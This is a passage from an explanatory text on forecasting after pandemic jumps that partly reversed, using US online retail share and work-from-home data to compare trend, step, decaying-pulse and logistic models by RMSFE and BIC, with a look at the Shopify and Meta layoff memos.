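In forecasts made two weeks ahead, most of the models overestimated Arizona's January 2021 peak and did not predict the decline. Banholzer and colleagues cite a study of Germany and Poland in which the combined forecasts of a group of people beat those of mechanistic models, which often overshot the peaks. People may have done better because they could account for a new restriction on the day it was announced, well before it affected case counts.

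## Online retail and remote work after a jump that partly reversed

Online shopping and remote work both jumped in the spring of 2020 and then fell back, as did long stays on Airbnb. The online share of US retail sales returned to roughly its old trend, but remote work settled far above its old level. A forecaster in mid-2020 had data on the jumps but not on the later declines.

### The online share of retail sales

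Each quarter, the US Census Bureau estimates what percentage of retail sales takes place online. The main rows of the table show the figures as of May 2026 from *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), a page in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. The last two rows show the revised figures FRED published in November.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
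| 2019 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| 2020 | 11.9 | 16.3 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| 2021 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| 2022 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| 2023 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| 2024 | 15.9 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 2025 | 16.0 | 16.3 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| 2026 | 16.9 | | | |
| 2025, revised | | | 17.1 | 17.3 |
| 2026, revised | 17.7 | 17.8 | 17.9 | |

In the second quarter of 2020 the share rose by 4.4 points, more than in the previous four years combined. It fell by 1.4 points in the next quarter, drifted down to 14.2% by mid-2022 and then grew again. It did not exceed its 2020 peak until the third quarter of 2025.

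Joining the revised figures to the older series would create a level shift that never happened, so the scores below use only the May figures. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) first put the online share of retail sales for the second quarter of 2026 at 17.1%, and the revision raised it to 17.8%. Yet the revision raised online sales for that quarter only from $340.2 billion to $341.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026). Most of the change in the share must therefore come from an estimate of total retail sales that is about 3% lower.

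### Four forecasts from mid-2020

From the end of 2016 to the end of 2019, the share rose from 8.2% to 11.2%, or 0.25 points a quarter. On that trend it would have been 11.7% in the second quarter of 2020, so the actual figure was 4.6 points too high. Write h for the number of quarters after that one. Four forecasters might have written:

- **Old trend:** 11.7 + 0.25h. The whole excess disappears at once.
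- **Permanent step:** 16.3 + 0.25h. The excess lasts and growth continues on top of it.
- **Decaying step:** 11.7 + 0.25h + 4.6·0.8^h. A fifth of the remaining excess disappears each quarter.
- **Logistic rise:** 11.2 + 10.2·σ(2.6h). The forecaster takes the second quarter for the midpoint and doubles the gain of 5.1 points since the end of 2019. A speed of 2.6 makes the curve pass through the first quarter's 11.9%.

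The decay rate of 0.8 is a guess taken from the hotel's autoregression. Nobody could have estimated it in mid-2020, because the share had not yet begun to fall.

| Quarter | Outcome | Old trend | Permanent step | Decaying step | Logistic rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2020 | 14.9 | 11.95 | 16.55 | 15.6 | 20.7 |
| Q2 2021 | 14.6 | 12.7 | 17.3 | 14.6 | 21.4 |
| Q2 2022 | 14.2 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 14.5 | 21.4 |
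| Q2 2023 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| Q2 2024 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 21.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 16.9 | 17.45 | 22.05 | 17.5 | 21.4 |

The old trend's error in the third quarter of 2020 is 14.9 − 11.95 = 2.95, and its square is 8.7. The squared errors for all 23 quarters through the first quarter of 2026 add up to 34.7. Their mean is 34.7 / 23 = 1.51, and its square root, the RMSFE, is 1.23. The next table repeats the calculation for the other forecasts and adds the last-value forecast, which is 16.3% in every quarter.

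| Forecast | Sum of squared errors | RMSFE, all 23 quarters | RMSFE, first 4 quarters | RMSFE, last 15 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying step | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Last value | 33.8 | 1.21 | 1.46 | 0.86 |
| Old trend | 34.7 | 1.23 | 2.56 | 0.45 |
| Permanent step | 374.2 | 4.03 | 2.11 | 4.52 |
| Logistic rise | 834.7 | 6.02 | 6.37 | 5.64 |

The decaying step has a much lower error than the other forecasts, even if the decay rate isn't exactly right. Its RMSFE would be 0.86 with a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.8, and 0.98 with 0.9. The permanent step was closer than the old trend for the first three quarters, but further off in every quarter after that. The last-value forecast did well partly by luck, since growth eventually brought the share back to 16.3%.

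The logistic forecaster could have chosen a lower ceiling, since any ceiling above 16.3% is compatible with the same three figures. A ceiling of 17% would have cut the RMSFE to 1.8. But the curve rises whichever of these ceilings is used, so the forecast for the third quarter of 2020, when the share fell, would still have been at least 1.4 points too high.

Whether the share returned to its old trend depends on which period is used to define that trend. The table projects the share forward from the end of 2019 to the first quarter of 2026 using growth from different periods. The actual share in that quarter was 16.9%.

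| Period used for the trend | Growth per quarter | Trend in Q1 2026 | Outcome minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.325 | 19.3 | −2.4 |
| 3 years | 0.25 | 17.45 | −0.55 |
| 5 years | 0.23 | 16.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 years | 0.18 | 15.6 | +1.3 |

An analyst who used ten years of growth would conclude that over a quarter of the jump had lasted, while one who used a single year would conclude that the pandemic had set online shopping back. These differences are large compared with the sampling error, since the standard error of a recent quarter's share is 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, based on Census Bureau figures.

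### What Shopify and Meta bet on

Shopify, which supplies software for online shops, cut about a tenth of its staff in July 2022. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, wrote in the memo announcing the cuts that the company had bet the online share would "permanently leap ahead by 5 or even 10 years" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). At one percentage point of growth a year, that means a leap of 5 to 10 points. Five points is close to the permanent step above, and 10 is close to the logistic rise.

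According to BetaKit, Lütke also says in the memo that the mix was "reverting to roughly where pre-Covid data would have suggested". The Census figures support this. In the first quarter of 2022 the share was 0.95 points above the three-year trend, or about one year ahead of trend instead of five.

Lütke also wrote that if there was a chance of the leap, Shopify had to expand to match it. This reason for the bet doesn't require the leap to have been likely. A hotel reasons the same way when it staffs for a high percentile of its forecast because shortages cost more than surpluses. A company that reasons this way can still end up with too many people.

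Meta cut more than 11,000 jobs, about 13% of its staff, in November 2022. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Message to Meta Employees*, Zuckerberg (2022) wrote that he and many others had expected "a permanent acceleration", so he had increased investment significantly. He wrote that online commerce had since returned to its earlier trends. Taken literally, an acceleration is a change of trend, which is a stronger forecast than Shopify's because the gap to the old path would keep widening. Zuckerberg also blamed the economic downturn, competition and the loss of data for targeting advertisements, so Meta's revenue is not a clean test of the forecast.

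Both executives were explaining layoffs two years after the decision, and neither message contains a forecast recorded in 2020. Companies whose bets succeeded had no reason to write such a message.

### Remote work settled at a new level

The best-known data on remote work in the United States come from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA), a monthly online survey that began in May 2020. *Why Working From Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021) reported that 62% of people working for pay were working from home that May and 50% in December. Before the pandemic, people worked about 5% of full workdays at home.

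The work-from-home rate then fell quickly and levelled off. Among people with a four-year degree, the yearly averages from 2020 to 2025 were 54.5%, 40.0%, 37.2%, 34.8%, 33.8% and 33.2% (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *SWAA September 2026 Updates*). For people with no more than a high school education, the rate fell from 31.4% to 23.9% in 2021 and has stayed near 20% since 2022. Across all workers, it was about 26% in July 2026. Monthly figures ranged from 24.5% to 27.3% between November 2025 and March 2026 (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026, *Work from Home Rate*).

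The rate for people with a four-year degree was down to 30.8% in the first part of 2026, so the plateau is not perfectly flat. Part of the early fall may be an artefact of a change in the survey question. Until November 2020 the survey asked people where they were currently working, and since November 2021 it has asked about each day of the previous week. Barrero and colleagues used a regression to bridge the months between.

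Two groups of researchers forecast a partial reversal of the jump in remote work while it was under way. In May 2020 the Atlanta Fed (2020) asked firms how much their full-time employees would work from home after the pandemic. The answers implied that 16.6% of working days would be at home, up from 5.5%. In January 2021 Barrero and colleagues forecast 22%, based on workers' reports of what their employers planned for 2022 and later, though they gave 20% in another version of the paper.

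How accurate these forecasts look depends on which survey they are compared with. Decker (2026), in *How Many People Work From Home?*, notes that online surveys such as SWAA give much higher rates than the American Time Use Survey, which puts the share of workdays worked from home at 19.8%. The table shows the SWAA and American Time Use Survey figures minus each forecast.

| Forecast | Share of days | Error against SWAA (26%) | Error against the time-use survey (19.8%) |
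|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old level | 5% | +21 | +15 |
| Firms, May 2020 | 16.6% | +9 | +3 |
| Employers' plans, January 2021 | 22% | +4 | −2 |
| December 2020 rate continues | 50% | −24 | −30 |

Decker also cites the Current Population Survey, in which people work only 14.3% of their hours at home. Against that figure, the firms' forecast would be 2 points too high and the January 2021 forecast 8 points too high. The definitions differ, so the exact errors mean little. But on any of these measures, the forecasts from surveys of plans were more accurate than forecasts of a full reversal or a permanent step.

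Barrero and colleagues also had reasons to expect part of the jump to last. Working from home had gone better than most people expected, the average worker had spent about $600 on equipment for it, and it carried less stigma than before. They also listed fear of crowds, which was more likely to fade. In the current version of the paper, they attribute over 90% of the lasting rise to what workers and firms learned from being forced to experiment. People had less to learn from being forced to shop online, because it was already familiar. That may be why the jump in online shopping faded, though this explanation was easier to find afterwards.

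### A model with two parts

A forecaster who expects a partial reversal can add a decaying pulse to a lasting step:

y_t = old path + Δ + P·δ^k + noise

where k is the number of periods since the jump, Δ is now the part that lasts, P is the part that fades, and δ is the fraction of P that survives each period. The pulse is the same as a temporary-change outlier. A hotel whose bookings jump from 100 to 120 and slide back to 108 has Δ = 8 and P = 12. The decaying step in online retail is the special case with Δ = 0.

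Two logistic curves of opposite sign can also describe this pattern:

y_t = old path + Δ₁·σ(κ₁(t − τ₁)) − Δ₂·σ(κ₂(t − τ₂)) + noise

The lasting part is then Δ₁ − Δ₂. This version lets the series stay near its peak for a while before it falls, whereas a pulse falls fastest at the start. Suppose the hotel's bookings jump to 120 in month 1 and have lost half of the 12 points by month 6. A pulse and a downward logistic with κ₂ = 0.5 then stay within a point of each other until month 6, but by month 9 the pulse is at 112.0 and the logistic at 110.2.

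If the break date is known, a single step has one parameter, a step plus a pulse has three, and two logistic curves have six. The BIC penalty is ln(n) per parameter, so with 12 quarters of data it is 5.0 higher for the step plus pulse than for the single step, and 12.4 higher for the two curves. Before the fall starts, the data contain no information about the extra parameters, so any forecast of the reversal depends entirely on the forecaster's assumptions.

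### When the data could tell the models apart

The calculations below use the online share of retail sales from 2018 on as a test. They fix the trend at 0.25 percentage points a quarter and fit the excess over that trend from the second quarter of 2020.

By early 2021, when the figure for the fourth quarter of 2020 came out, the data clearly favoured a partial reversal over a permanent step. The excess had fallen from 4.6 points to 2.95 and then 2.80, and adding the pulse to the single step improved the fit term in BIC by 15.5, three times the penalty.

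They did not show how much of the jump would last. Three observations determine the three parameters exactly. The excess fell by 1.65 points and then by 0.15, so δ = 0.15/1.65 = 0.09. The pulse is P = 1.65/(1 − 0.09) = 1.8, which leaves a lasting step of 2.8. The table shows how the least-squares estimate changed as more data arrived.

| Data up to | Estimated lasting step | Forecast for Q1 2026 (outcome 16.9) |
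|---|---|---|
| Q4 2020 | 2.8 | 20.2 |
| Q2 2021 | 2.0 | 19.5 |
| Q4 2021 | 1.2 | 18.6 |
| Q2 2022 | −0.2 | 17.3 |

A forecaster with the right kind of model would still have overestimated the lasting step for more than a year, because the share paused near 15% for three quarters and the model fitted that pause as the new level. The BIC difference was 1.1 in favour of keeping the lasting step at the end of 2020, about zero in mid-2021 and 1.1 in favour of dropping it at the end of 2021. Differences this small are weak evidence for either choice, and a different trend would change them.

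Setting Δ to zero from the start would have given a much better forecast for online retail but a very poor one for remote work. The three-point calculation does reasonably well for remote work. The yearly averages for people with a four-year degree fell by 14.5 points in 2021 and by 2.8 in 2022, so δ = 2.8/14.5 = 0.19 and the implied plateau is 36.5%, compared with an actual 33.2% in 2025. But that estimate needs the full-year average for 2022, and the surveys of employers' plans had given a usable answer roughly two to two and a half years earlier.
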